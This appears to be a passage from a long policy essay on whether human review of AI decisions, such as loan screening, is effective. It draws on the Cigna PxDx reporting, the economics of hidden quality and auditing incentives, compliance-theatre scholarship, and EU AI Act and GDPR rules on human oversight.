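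Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since automated their analysis. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), AI agents searched for experiments with generative AI, read them and extracted the numbers. By October 2026 they had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination was again worse than the better of the two, by 0.35. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the extracted numbers may be wrong, but such errors would be unlikely to reproduce the earlier pattern by chance.

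For oversight, the relevant comparison is with AI alone. A vendor can truthfully advertise that loan officers make better decisions with its tool than without it, even if the AI would have done better still with no officer. The policy scholar Ben Green has long argued that people often can't do what oversight laws expect of them, and these averages are consistent with that. But they don't show that human review is generally harmful. Results vary enormously between experiments, and averages can hide rare, serious errors that a person would catch. Choosing the better of humans alone and AI alone after seeing the scores also biases the comparison slightly against the combination.

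### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Experiments require the reviewer to look at each case, which doesn't always happen in practice. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported for ProPublica that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, were rejecting patients' claims without opening their files. "We literally click and submit," one former company doctor told them. The claims had gone through an algorithm called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis".

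ProPublica reported that Cigna denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, and that its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each (cited in NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed*, 2025). That adds up to about 100 hours of doctors' time.

A doctor can't read a patient's file in a review this short, so the doctors must have caught almost none of the errors that were visible only in the records. The figure doesn't measure how many of the denials were wrong. If the algorithm made almost no mistakes, the doctors had almost nothing to catch, but nobody could have learned that from their approvals.

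Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In a statement quoted in Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, Cigna called the suit "baseless" and said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx. In March 2025, a federal judge allowed claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty to continue, given Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate whether care is needed, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge also accepted that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment.

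That second point is an obstacle for patients generally. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*, insurers sometimes deny that an algorithm handled a claim at all, and plaintiffs can struggle to prove otherwise.

The case had not gone to trial by late August 2026. Georgetown Law's docket, *Kisting Leung et al v Cigna Corporation et al*, lists an order of dismissal on 13 August, but that doesn't seem to have ended the whole case, because the parties filed a joint stipulation in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* on 24 August. By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the two sides had agreed to share witness interviews with a second class action over PxDx, in Connecticut.

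### What raises the catch rate, and what it costs

Giving reviewers more time is the most obvious improvement. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, a study of AI that screens job applicants, found that the quality of people's decisions depended on how intensively they verified the AI's output. Suppose the lender's two teams differ only in review time, with the weaker team spending one minute on each application and the stronger team spending five. Over 10,000 applications, the stronger team would work 667 more hours and prevent 250 more errors, which is about 2 hours and 40 minutes of extra work per prevented error.

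Careful review is well worth its cost to a lender when it prevents a bad loan of €10,000, but it is a pure cost when it prevents the refusal of a good applicant who would then have borrowed elsewhere. A lender acting only in its own interest would therefore pay for careful review of approvals before refusals. A vendor that advertises fast reviews would have to give up its main selling point to offer careful ones.

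Another option is to have the officer make a judgement before seeing the AI's. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on anchoring, which finds that people are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its answer before forming their own. The knee study suggests this could help, since the clinicians did better without the AI on the scans it got wrong. But unaided readings took longer, averaging 14.0 seconds compared with 9.4 seconds for assisted ones. In about 18% of cases, either the clinician alone or the AI was right and the other was wrong, and someone would have to take a second look at those. For a lender that bought the AI to save labor, having officers judge every application first removes most of the saving.

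A less demanding option is to hide the AI's answer only when it is likely to mislead. The knee researchers simulated this by withholding the AI's diagnosis for 16 of the 200 scans and substituting what the clinicians had said without it. The number of misleading cases fell from 132 to 77, but total errors fell only from 290 to 265, and the researchers had used the same data to choose which diagnoses to hide. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) explores a similar idea, using additional models to choose which predictions to withhold, and reports that it can improve joint performance. A vendor could build this into a review tool, but it would need to test its customers' staff to learn when the AI misleads them.

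Building a reviewer's authority into software is easier than getting managers to support it. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a Cigna doctor who caught errors in files prepared by nurses, including wrong names and wrong body parts. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, and Day's correction avoided a near-certain denial. Day said her bosses put her on a performance plan and told her to work faster. People made these errors, not an AI, but a loan officer checking an AI's output under a quota faces the same choice between catching mistakes and keeping up.

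Giving officers real authority lowers the lender's output. The lender also has to tell officers what an override is for. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals could override as much as they liked, and many did so to follow their own preferences. More authority without guidance could raise f as well as h.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work to list four things an effective overseer needs: authority, or "causal power"; enough knowledge to recognise a problem; control over their own actions, which fatigue can undermine; and the motivation to do the job properly. In the paper's workshops, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They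 preferred to look for the AI's known weaknesses and for borderline grades. The workshops were small and did not measure how many errors each approach caught, so this preference may reflect what people find tolerable more than what works.

Reducing the workload is probably the best supported of these measures, because Anthropic's testers did much worse after 50 prompts. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate pauses at important moments. Shorter shifts mean hiring more officers or reviewing fewer applications. They also affect a staffing firm's earnings. A firm that charges per case loses money on every extra minute of care, while one that charges by the hour can work slowly without losing money but has no particular reason to catch more errors.

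Even a rested officer may get worse over the years. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues think this applies to AI agents too, and want organisations to protect reviewers' skills. The lender could do this by having officers decide a share of applications without AI. It would lose some of the labor savings but learn how accurate its officers are on their own.

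## Why can buyers not tell good oversight from bad?

Suppose the stronger and weaker review teams from the earlier example work for rival staffing firms. The careful firm spends five minutes on each application and the other spends one. Both can give buyers a complete log, so the careful firm has trouble explaining why it charges more.

### Bad quality can drive out good

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) worked out what happens when sellers know the quality of what they sell and buyers know only the average. His main example is used cars. Suppose the values owners place on their cars are spread evenly from nothing to €2,000, and buyers value every car at 50% more than its owner does. If buyers could see the quality, every car could be sold at a price that suited both sides.

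If buyers can't tell good cars from bad, all cars sell at the same price. At €1,000, only people whose cars are worth less than €1,000 to them will sell. Those cars are worth €500 on average to their owners and €750 to buyers, so nobody pays €1,000. If the price falls to €750, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them too, and the average value falls again. In this example, no car sells at any price. Akerlof concludes that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest trade it drives out, as well as the money that cheated buyers lose.

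Like the owner of a good car, the careful staffing firm has to match the price of a worse competitor, here a firm whose reviewers spend a fifth of the time on each application. Unlike disappointed car buyers, who can stay out of the market, a lender with a legal duty has to arrange some kind of oversight. Demand can therefore keep growing while quality stays low, and forecasts of rising spending on governance software are not evidence that the software works.

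Honest information can help a lot even when incomplete. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had people make predictions, such as whether a hotel review was fake, or delegate them to one of ten AI systems, some of which were bad. With no information about quality, participants used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. Showing each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, helped them avoid the bad ones. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems.

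Even when participants could see both scores, they delegated only about 58% of predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time. Disclosure didn't fully solve the problem, but the study suggests that a published catch rate would help lenders choose between review services. However, a vendor reporting its own catch rate would have a reason to exaggerate it, which the researchers did not.

### Quality that stays hidden after purchase

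Economists sort goods by when buyers can judge their quality. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter use clothes as an example of a search good, because shoppers can inspect them before buying. Wine is their example of an experience good, because buyers have to drink it to learn whether they like it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. Their example is the removal of an appendix. A patient who feels fine afterwards cannot tell from that whether the appendix was diseased.

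The lender's review tool has qualities of all three kinds. The lender can try the override button in a demonstration, and will know within weeks whether officers find the screen convenient. But it could use the tool for years without learning its officers' catch rate. Unpaid loans eventually reveal some wrong approvals, but wrong refusals mostly stay hidden. Even when the lender finds a mistake, it may not know whether to blame the tool, the officer or the workload.

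Credence quality is expensive but possible to judge. A seeded-error test can measure the catch rate, if the lender pays for it and is willing to learn the result.

Competition can restrain some sellers of credence goods. *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?* (Rasch and Waibel, 2015) found that it lowers German garages' incentive to overcharge. A lender buying human review could likewise get several quotes, which should keep prices down. This would do less for quality, because every seller would promise the same human review of every case.

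### Effort goes to whatever the buyer measures

Paying for the things a buyer can count, such as completed reviews, can backfire. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One of their examples is paying teachers according to students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which are harder to measure.

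In their formal model, a worker divides attention between a task the employer can measure and one it can't. The worker cares only about the total amount of effort, and is willing to do some work without a bonus. If the employer pays even a small bonus for the measured task, the worker puts all their effort into it, because time spent on the other task earns no bonus. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer is better off paying only a fixed wage. The worker then has no reason to favor either task and is willing to divide the time as the employer asks.

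A loan officer who earns a bonus for each completed review will therefore complete more reviews and look less carefully for mistakes. A vendor has a similar incentive when customers judge it by whether its logs are complete. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers should give easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. The lender could have software or a clerk keep the records, and pay its loan officers a flat wage to think about the applications. Real workers would respond less sharply to a bonus than the model's, since many would keep doing careful work out of professional pride. But a flat wage gives officers no financial reason to do more than they would do anyway.

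The natural alternative is to pay reviewers for correct decisions, but Yin, Su and Li (2026) show in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that this becomes very expensive as the AI improves. If an AI is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who accepts everything it produces is also right 99% of the time. Careful work raises that figure only slightly, so the reward for a correct decision has to be large to make the extra effort worthwhile.

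Suppose careful review takes effort that the officer values at €1 per case and catches 70% of the AI's errors, while careless review catches none. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, care raises the chance of a correct decision by 3.5 percentage points, so the lender must pay about €29 for each correct decision to make up for the €1 of effort. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, the payment rises to about €143. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment scheme based only on accuracy, the required payment rises as the AI's errors become rarer. More complicated schemes may slow this rise but can't stop it.

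The proposed solution is to plant errors and pay officers a bonus for catching them. If the lender planted errors in 5% of cases and paid €29 for each one caught, checking would be worth the officer's effort no matter how rarely the AI itself made mistakes, and the bonuses would cost the lender only about €1 per case. The scheme works only if officers can't tell which errors are planted. It also needs a penalty for wrong overrides, which the model leaves out. Without one, an officer who can only approve or refuse could collect every bonus by reversing every recommendation.

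### When the seller pays the judge

A lender that doesn't trust vendors' claims could look for a certificate from an outside assessor. But the assessor has its own incentives, particularly if the vendor chooses and pays it. This arrangement is called "issuer pays", after the companies and banks that pay agencies to rate the bonds they issue.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a rating agency that privately learns something about whether an investment is good. The agency proposes a rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants that rating published. Issuers don't pay for bad ratings, so the agency gives a good rating to an investment it believes is bad whenever its fee exceeds the loss it expects from damage to its reputation.

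The same calculation applies to an auditor that certifies the lender's oversight. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the auditor earns €40,000 only if the lender accepts the certificate. If it certifies empty oversight, there is a 1% chance that someone finds out and it loses €2 million of future business. The expected loss is €20,000, less than the fee, so the auditor issues the certificate. An auditor that charges the same whatever the result has less reason to certify empty oversight, although it may still want the client to come back. In the model, agencies are more inclined to inflate ratings for more important customers.

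More competition among assessors can make this problem worse. Bolton and colleagues find that two rating agencies often produce a less efficient market than one, because an issuer can get a rating from both and publish only the more flattering one. This works because some investors take ratings at face value. For a certificate of oversight, the trusting readers might be the lender's business customers, or even a regulator with too little time to check the oversight itself.

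Reputation probably protects buyers less in the oversight market than in Bolton and colleagues' model. They assume that when an investment defaults, investors can tell whether the agency lied, which they acknowledge is somewhat extreme. A certificate of oversight has no equivalent of a default, because the errors that officers miss are scattered across thousands of decisions, and nobody outside the lender is likely to add them up.

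*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that credible third-party audits make the quality of safety and governance more visible, so competition can reward higher standards and not only better marketing. An audit that measured catch rates could do this for human oversight if buyers chose vendors by the results. But *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which also argues for independent certification, concedes that certification may not change behavior if buyers do not care enough.

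### When the buyer needs only proof

Unlike a used-car buyer, who wants a good car, a lender that buys oversight may want only something to show a regulator. In that case, better information about quality won't change what it buys.

A hypothetical lender has 100,000 applications to review. Careful review costs €6 per case and click-through review costs €0.50, a difference of €550,000 in total. Both produce a complete log. With click-through review, the lender has a 5% chance of being fined €5 million for reviews that are only a formality, which is an expected cost of €250,000. Even if careful review removed this risk entirely, click-through review would still save the lender €300,000 on average.

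The cheap product costs the lender less overall unless the lender itself would bear more than €300,000 of the harm that careful review prevents, or the chance of a fine is above 11%. At 11%, the expected fine is €550,000, the same as the extra cost of careful review.

Much of the harm falls on applicants. If the AI's error rate is again 5% and the catch rates are 70% and 20%, careful review catches 2,500 more errors than click-through review. If each error does €500 of harm, of which the lender bears €100, careful review prevents €1.25 million of harm for an extra €550,000, which is clearly worth it for society. But the lender saves only €250,000 in harm and €250,000 in expected fines, which is less than the extra cost, so it still buys click-through review even though it knows exactly how good each product is.

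A fine that doesn't grow with the number of cases gives large lenders the least reason to pay for careful review. For a lender with 10,000 applications, careful review would cost only €55,000 more, so the same expected fine would easily justify it.

The example assumes that the lender cares only about money and knows roughly how likely it is to be fined. Managers who worry about bad press, or about treating applicants fairly, might pay for careful review anyway. The example also assumes that the log doesn't affect the chance of a fine. In practice, convincing logs may make a fine less likely, and the vendor would then be selling that protection along with the cheap review.

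### A model of proxy compliance

The lender in the example chooses between two finished products. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) model the vendor's earlier decision about how good to make its product. In the bad outcome, which they call proxy compliance, the vendor meets the visible requirement but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

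The two players who make choices are an AI vendor and a deployer, such as the lender. A regulator applies penalties according to fixed rules. The game has three steps:

1. The vendor chooses its auditability, t, meaning how easily others can gather evidence about the product, and its mitigation, x, meaning how much it does to prevent harm. (The paper calls mitigation e.)
2. The deployer sees both choices and decides whether to buy. If it buys, it chooses how much to monitor the product, m, and becomes partly locked in.
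3. Harm either happens or doesn't. If it does and there is usable evidence, the regulator can penalise the vendor.

The model covers AI products in general, but it is easy to apply to a vendor that sells the lender both the loan-screening system and the review tool. Auditability would include the logs and any access for outside testers. Mitigation might mean fixing the AI's errors or redesigning the screen so officers notice more of them. Monitoring would include the lender's own seeded-error tests.

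The chance of harm, q, starts at a level θ and falls one for one with mitigation, so q = θ − x until it reaches zero. The chance of usable evidence, p, rises with both auditability and monitoring. If the lender buys, the payoffs are:

Vendor: B − c(t) − c(x) − λF × q × (p + Δ)

Lender: V − I − c(m) − κ × q × (1 − δp/(1 + s))

B is the vendor's benefit from the sale, and each c is a cost that rises increasingly steeply. The last term in the vendor's payoff is its expected penalty, where λF sets the size and Δ is the extra exposure from independent audits. The lender gets value V from the product and pays I to integrate it. κ measures how much the lender suffers from any harm, and δ is the share of this it can recover if it has evidence. Switching costs, s, reduce that share, because a lender that can't credibly threaten to leave has less power to demand compensation.

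The lender buys only if auditability meets a fixed procurement minimum, such as a certificate or a list of required documents. The vendor meets that minimum and does no more, because further auditability would cost money without winning extra business. It would also make a penalty more likely, since the lender would monitor a little less, but not by enough to offset the extra evidence.

Mitigation also costs money, but it benefits the vendor by making harm, and therefore penalties, less likely. The vendor also benefits because a less worried lender monitors less and produces less evidence. The vendor keeps improving the product until the next improvement would cost more than it saves in expected penalties.

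Switching costs weaken this incentive. If the lender has trained its officers on the tool and can't easily move its records, it would struggle to switch vendors. Evidence of a problem is then less useful to it, so it monitors less. The vendor therefore faces fewer penalties and has less reason to prevent harm, but the product's paperwork doesn't change.

In the worked example, θ is 0.6, the floor is 0.2, and all the other constants in the formulas are 1 except s and Δ, which vary. The best level of mitigation for society is 0.6, which eliminates harm. When the vendor's choice falls short of this, the two players' choices satisfy:

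x = 1 − exp(−0.2 − m)/(1 + m) + Δ

m = (0.6 − x) × exp(−0.2 − m)/(1 + s)

Burnat and Davidson solve the model for three settings:

| Setting | Switching cost, s | Independent audit, Δ | Monitoring, m | Mitigation, x | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no independent audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching only | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

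Easier switching more than triples monitoring and cuts expected harm by about 27%. Even if switching were free, expected harm would still be about 0.21 under the same equations, so lock-in makes the problem worse but isn't its only cause. Adding the independent audit eliminates harm, and the lender stops monitoring because it has nothing left to find.

The third setting combines two reforms, but the audit alone brings harm to zero. In this example, any Δ above about 0.42 is enough, however high the switching costs are. The vendor still stops at the procurement floor. A vendor that provides only the required documents may therefore be doing little to prevent harm or preventing all of it, and a buyer can't tell which from the documents.

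### How much the model shows

This argument depends heavily on the fixed floor for auditability. The vendor stops there because, in the model, being easier to audit brings it no extra sales. If some lenders paid more for a product that outsiders could test, at least some vendors would go further. Raising the floor increases mitigation in the model because auditability helps people find evidence of harm. Requiring documents that reveal nothing wouldn't have this effect.

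The model also assumes that the lender sees how much mitigation the vendor has done, which is nearly the opposite of Akerlof's problem. The lender knows the product is poor and buys it anyway, because its decision depends only on the floor. In the real oversight market, the lender often can't see mitigation. The vendor would then have less reason to improve its product, because the lender wouldn't notice the improvement and so wouldn't monitor less. If the vendor treats monitoring as fixed and the lender guesses mitigation correctly, expected harm rises from 0.37 to about 0.39 in the first setting and from 0.27 to about 0.33 in the second. Hidden quality makes the result somewhat worse, but proxy compliance occurs even when the lender can see quality.

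The numbers in the example are chosen, not estimated. Setting Δ to 1 makes the independent audit several times as powerful as all the evidence from the vendor and the lender combined, since p is at most 0.26 in the first two settings. It isn't surprising that this eliminates harm. A weak audit, or one by an assessor who wants to please the vendor, would add much less to Δ. Burnat and Davidson make this point and warn that third-party audits can become another form of proxy compliance.

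The model is best read as showing that proxy compliance can arise even when everyone involved chooses sensibly and no one lies. It can't show how common this is. Burnat and Davidson call the example illustrative and say the model doesn't establish that any particular firm or sector behaves this way. Researchers could test its predictions, such as that customers who are more locked in will monitor less and suffer more harm, even though their vendors' documents look the same.

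### Can reputation keep sellers honest?

The model has one vendor and one sale, so it leaves out the vendor's wish for repeat customers, which is the usual reason to trust a business. Akerlof lists brand names among the remedies for hidden quality, along with guarantees and licences, because customers can punish a bad brand by buying less of it. A review firm that cut corners might likewise lose every lender it worked for.

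Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the threat of losing customers is strong enough to keep a firm honest. They assume that no court enforces promises about quality, but that if a firm cheats one customer, all the others know by the next period and stop buying. Even then, the firm stays honest only if its future profits from honest work are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating, so its price must be higher than the cost of good work. If competition pushes the price down to cost, an honest firm has no future profits to lose, so it cheats.

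Suppose a review firm charges the lender €6.60 per case for careful review that costs €6. On 100,000 cases a year, it makes €60,000 a year. At a 5% interest rate, earning that forever is worth €1.2 million today. If the firm secretly switches to click-through review at €0.50 per case, it makes €610,000 a year until someone notices. Cheating is worth about €580,000 today if the lender finds out after one year, €1.13 million after two and €1.66 million after three, so the firm does better by cheating if it goes unnoticed for three years, but slightly worse if it is caught after two.

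Buyers struggle to judge oversight mainly because it takes so long to find out whether it works. Klein and Leffler write about qualities that customers notice once they use the product, such as a quiet motor or colors that don't run, but a lender might never notice that its reviewers have stopped reading. The same problem weakens another signal they discuss, heavy spending on advertising. This spending can reassure buyers because the firm would lose the money if customers left, but customers leave only if they learn that the firm has cheated.

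Customers also have to care whether reviewers catch the AI's errors. If lenders mainly want to avoid fines, they will return to a vendor whose clients pass inspections, and recommend it to others. That vendor could earn an excellent reputation for satisfying regulators while its reviewers miss most of the errors.

Seeded-error tests could make reputation a stronger deterrent to cheating. If the lender tested the review firm every three months, the firm would gain only about €150,000 from cheating before the lender noticed, far less than the €1.2 million it stood to lose. The deterrent would be stronger still if lenders shared their results. But the tests cost money and might reveal failures that the lender would then have to fix, so a lender that wanted only proof of oversight would have little reason to run them.

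## How do paperwork and procedures come to count as compliance?

A lender that wants only proof of oversight needs regulators and courts to accept that proof. Since the 1970s, sociologists and legal scholars have studied how such proof comes to be accepted, mostly in schools, employment law and data protection. Critics call the result compliance theater, meaning procedures that an organisation maintains mainly to show others.

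### Formal structure and daily work

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977) argued that organisations have many offices, policies and job titles because outsiders expect them, even though they do little for efficiency. A school with certified teachers and an approved curriculum looks like a proper school, and it keeps its funding whether or not the pupils learn much. Where the expected structure would get in the way of the work, the organisation keeps the structure but lets staff work as they see fit, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. It also avoids inspecting the results closely, because that would expose the gap between the structure and the work.

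For the lender, this could mean a written oversight policy, a named head of oversight, and officers who clear hundreds of applications a day. Nobody has to lie, because the manager who wrote the policy assumes the officers follow it, and the officers assume someone else has checked the AI. Meyer and Rowan's paper offers a theory with illustrations, so it helps explain why a lender might avoid measuring its catch rate but can't show how many lenders do.

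Outside audits don't necessarily show whether oversight works. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. Auditors had trouble judging whether a doctor treated patients well, so they often checked the hospital's own system for controlling quality. Organisations responded by building systems that were easy to audit. The lender's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate fits this pattern closely, because it covers the lender's management system and not its officers' decisions.

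Power thought audits could fail in two ways. Sometimes a separate department produces documents for the auditor and everyone else carries on as before. In other organisations, the audit changes the work itself because people spend more time on tasks that leave a record. A loan officer, for example, might spend less time reading each application and more time typing a justification for approving it. Power draws on British cases and doesn't measure whether the audited organisations would have done better without audits. Auditing also replaced trust that professionals hadn't always deserved.

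### How judges came to accept employers' procedures

Meyer, Rowan and Power explain why organisations produce evidence of good conduct. The sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how that evidence can change what the law means. Her book *Working Law* (2016) traces the process in American employment law, in six steps:

1. Legislators pass a vague law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers but didn't define it.
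2. Professionals interpret the law for employers. Personnel managers and lawyers warned of lawsuits and recommended remedies, often ones that their own professions could supply.
3. Employers adopt visible structures, such as anti-discrimination policies and internal complaint procedures. They copy one another until a company without them looks negligent.
4. Managers' priorities reshape the law inside the company. Complaint handlers treat possible discrimination as a personality clash or bad management, and try to restore calm.
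5. Employees and their lawyers begin to treat the structures as the law. Someone whose internal complaint fails may conclude that there is no case.
6. Judges treat the existence of a policy or procedure as evidence that the employer didn't discriminate, without asking how well it works.

The US Supreme Court gave complaint procedures legal weight in two 1998 cases, *Faragher* and *Ellerth*. An employer can now defend itself against some claims of harassment by a supervisor if it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and the employee unreasonably failed to use its procedures. The word "reasonable" allows judges to examine whether a procedure works, but Edelman argues that judges often fail to do this.

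Edelman had unusually good evidence for a theory of this kind. A 1992 study surveyed 346 organisations to track how compliance structures spread. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When Organizations Rule*, then analysed more than a thousand federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly mentioned employers' structures, treated them as relevant, and deferred to them without examining whether they were adequate. Most disputes end without a written opinion, though, so the study can't show how the structures affected employees who settled or never sued.

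### When the interpreter is a software vendor

An employer can ask its lawyer to justify an interpretation. Kenneth Bamberger's *Technologies of Compliance* (2010) argued that compliance software makes such interpretations harder to see. A programmer has to turn a word like "reasonable" into fields and thresholds, and the customer sees only the result. The lender's review tool might mark a review "complete" once an officer has opened the file and clicked. Someone at the vendor decided that this counts as a review, and the lender's lawyers may never learn of that decision.

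Bamberger drew on the risk software that banks used before the 2008 financial crisis. Its precise figures hid doubtful assumptions. Banks had many other reasons to take too much risk, so the crisis illustrates the danger but can't show how much of the damage the software caused.

Ari Waldman applied Edelman's theory to data protection in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), using interviews with privacy professionals and material on vendors' products. He argued that vendors turn broad privacy duties into the checklists, assessments and records that their products can generate. A customer with no privacy lawyer may then mistake the vendor's list for the law. His evidence shows how vendors' definitions reach their customers, but not how often customers are misled or how much privacy anyone loses.

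AI oversight vendors already do something similar. A customer who relied on SupraWall's list of Article 14 requirements wouldn't know that the Act mentions automation bias.

### Self-assessment and the presumption of conformity

Edelman's first three steps are easy to see in the market for AI oversight. Article 14 requires "effective" oversight without defining it, consultants and vendors say what it means, and their customers buy approval queues and logs. The later steps depend on disputes that can't arise under Article 14 until the high-risk duties begin to apply in December 2027.

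The AI Act also formally allows a system to be presumed compliant on the basis of procedure. For most uses on the Annex III list, including credit, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and checks that its design process matches the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. No outside body has to examine the loan-screening system before it goes on sale. The lender, as deployer, does not go through a conformity assessment.

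According to European Parliament Research, a high-risk system is presumed to meet the AI Act's requirements if it conforms to harmonised standards cited in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers, and a regulator can still challenge it. But the provider no longer has to argue from scratch about what "effective" means. The Act provides in advance a kind of deference that American judges took decades to start giving to employers' procedures.

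Who writes the standards therefore matters. The European Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained that large technology companies dominate the drafting committee and that its membership and minutes are not public. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. The Commission had told the campaigners that it wasn't responsible for the standards' content. In her letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho pointed out that the EU's Court of Justice regards harmonised standards as part of EU law.

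The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, published the outcome in November 2026 in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*. She found no maladministration and concluded that standards receive "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves them, though she suggested ways to make the drafting more transparent. This review is a real safeguard, whereas no public body vetted the complaint procedures of the employers Edelman studied before judges began to rely on them. But reviewing a standard's text does not test whether people who follow it catch errors.

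### The unfinished standard on human oversight

The Commission has so far cited only one standard, EN 18286 on quality management. It did so on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. The Estonian standards body EVS links the standard mainly to Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system.

Human oversight has a separate standard, prEN 18229-3, which is still a draft. The German standards body took public comments on it until 7 October 2026, according to its catalogue entry for *AI trustworthiness framework*. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets a delayed AI standard skip the final vote if the draft gets a positive result at the comment stage. The committee would then deal with the comments in the next edition.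 If the oversight standard takes this route, providers could be following its first edition before the committee has addressed objections to it.

The contents list published by DIN, the German standards body, suggests that the draft covers much more than stop buttons. It has headings on overloaded overseers, situations where a person can't intervene in real time, and limits on the risk a provider may leave to the deployer. Another heading is "Testing for automation bias", although the material on automation bias fits on one page of about 30. The content of that page matters a great deal, because a provider could test whether a warning appears on the screen or whether real loan officers notice wrong recommendations, and only the second test would produce a catch rate.

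Until the Commission cites the oversight standard, a vendor has to be careful about what it claims:

| Claim | Can it be true in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| "Reviewers can override or stop the AI" | Yes, if the controls work |
| "We designed this with the draft European standard in mind" | Yes, but this brings no presumption of conformity and the text may change |
| "Our quality management follows EN 18286" | Yes, but this gives no presumption that the product meets Article 14 |
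| "The law presumes that our product meets Article 14" | No |
| "Buying this makes you compliant" | No, because the lender's own duties depend on its staff and managers |
| "Reviewers caught 70% of planted errors in our test" | Yes, if they did, and no standard is needed |

The claim about quality management is the easiest to use misleadingly. The consumer group ANEC says in a notice in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that EN 18286 "also addresses" measures on human oversight. A vendor could repeat this accurately and still leave buyers thinking that meeting the standard satisfies Article 14.

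Even after citation, the presumption will apply only to high-risk AI systems, so a company that sells only a review screen can't pass it on to the lender. It also won't cover the lender's duty under Article 26 to give officers training and authority.

### The legal reward for naming a human

Data protection law gives companies another reason to put a person in the process. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions, such as loan refusals, that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company avoids these restrictions if it can show that a person made the decision. Otherwise, it can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the affected person's explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must also let the affected person ask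 for human intervention, give their views and contest the decision.

Wilson and colleagues note that a proposed EU directive on AI liability, which the Commission later withdrew, created a similar incentive by excluding systems in which a human played a role. Employers in New York City have used a comparable gap in a law on hiring software.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the ways people take part in AI decisions, reads Article 22 of the GDPR as a test of whether a human was present, and Article 14 of the AI Act as a test of whether oversight is effective. This is a little unfair to the GDPR, because European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that a company can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. But a regulator still has to discover the fabrication, and a complete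 log of approvals makes that harder.

The Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA refused to give details, citing trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. On that view, SCHUFA had no decision to explain, and the bank couldn't explain the score because it had never seen the calculation.

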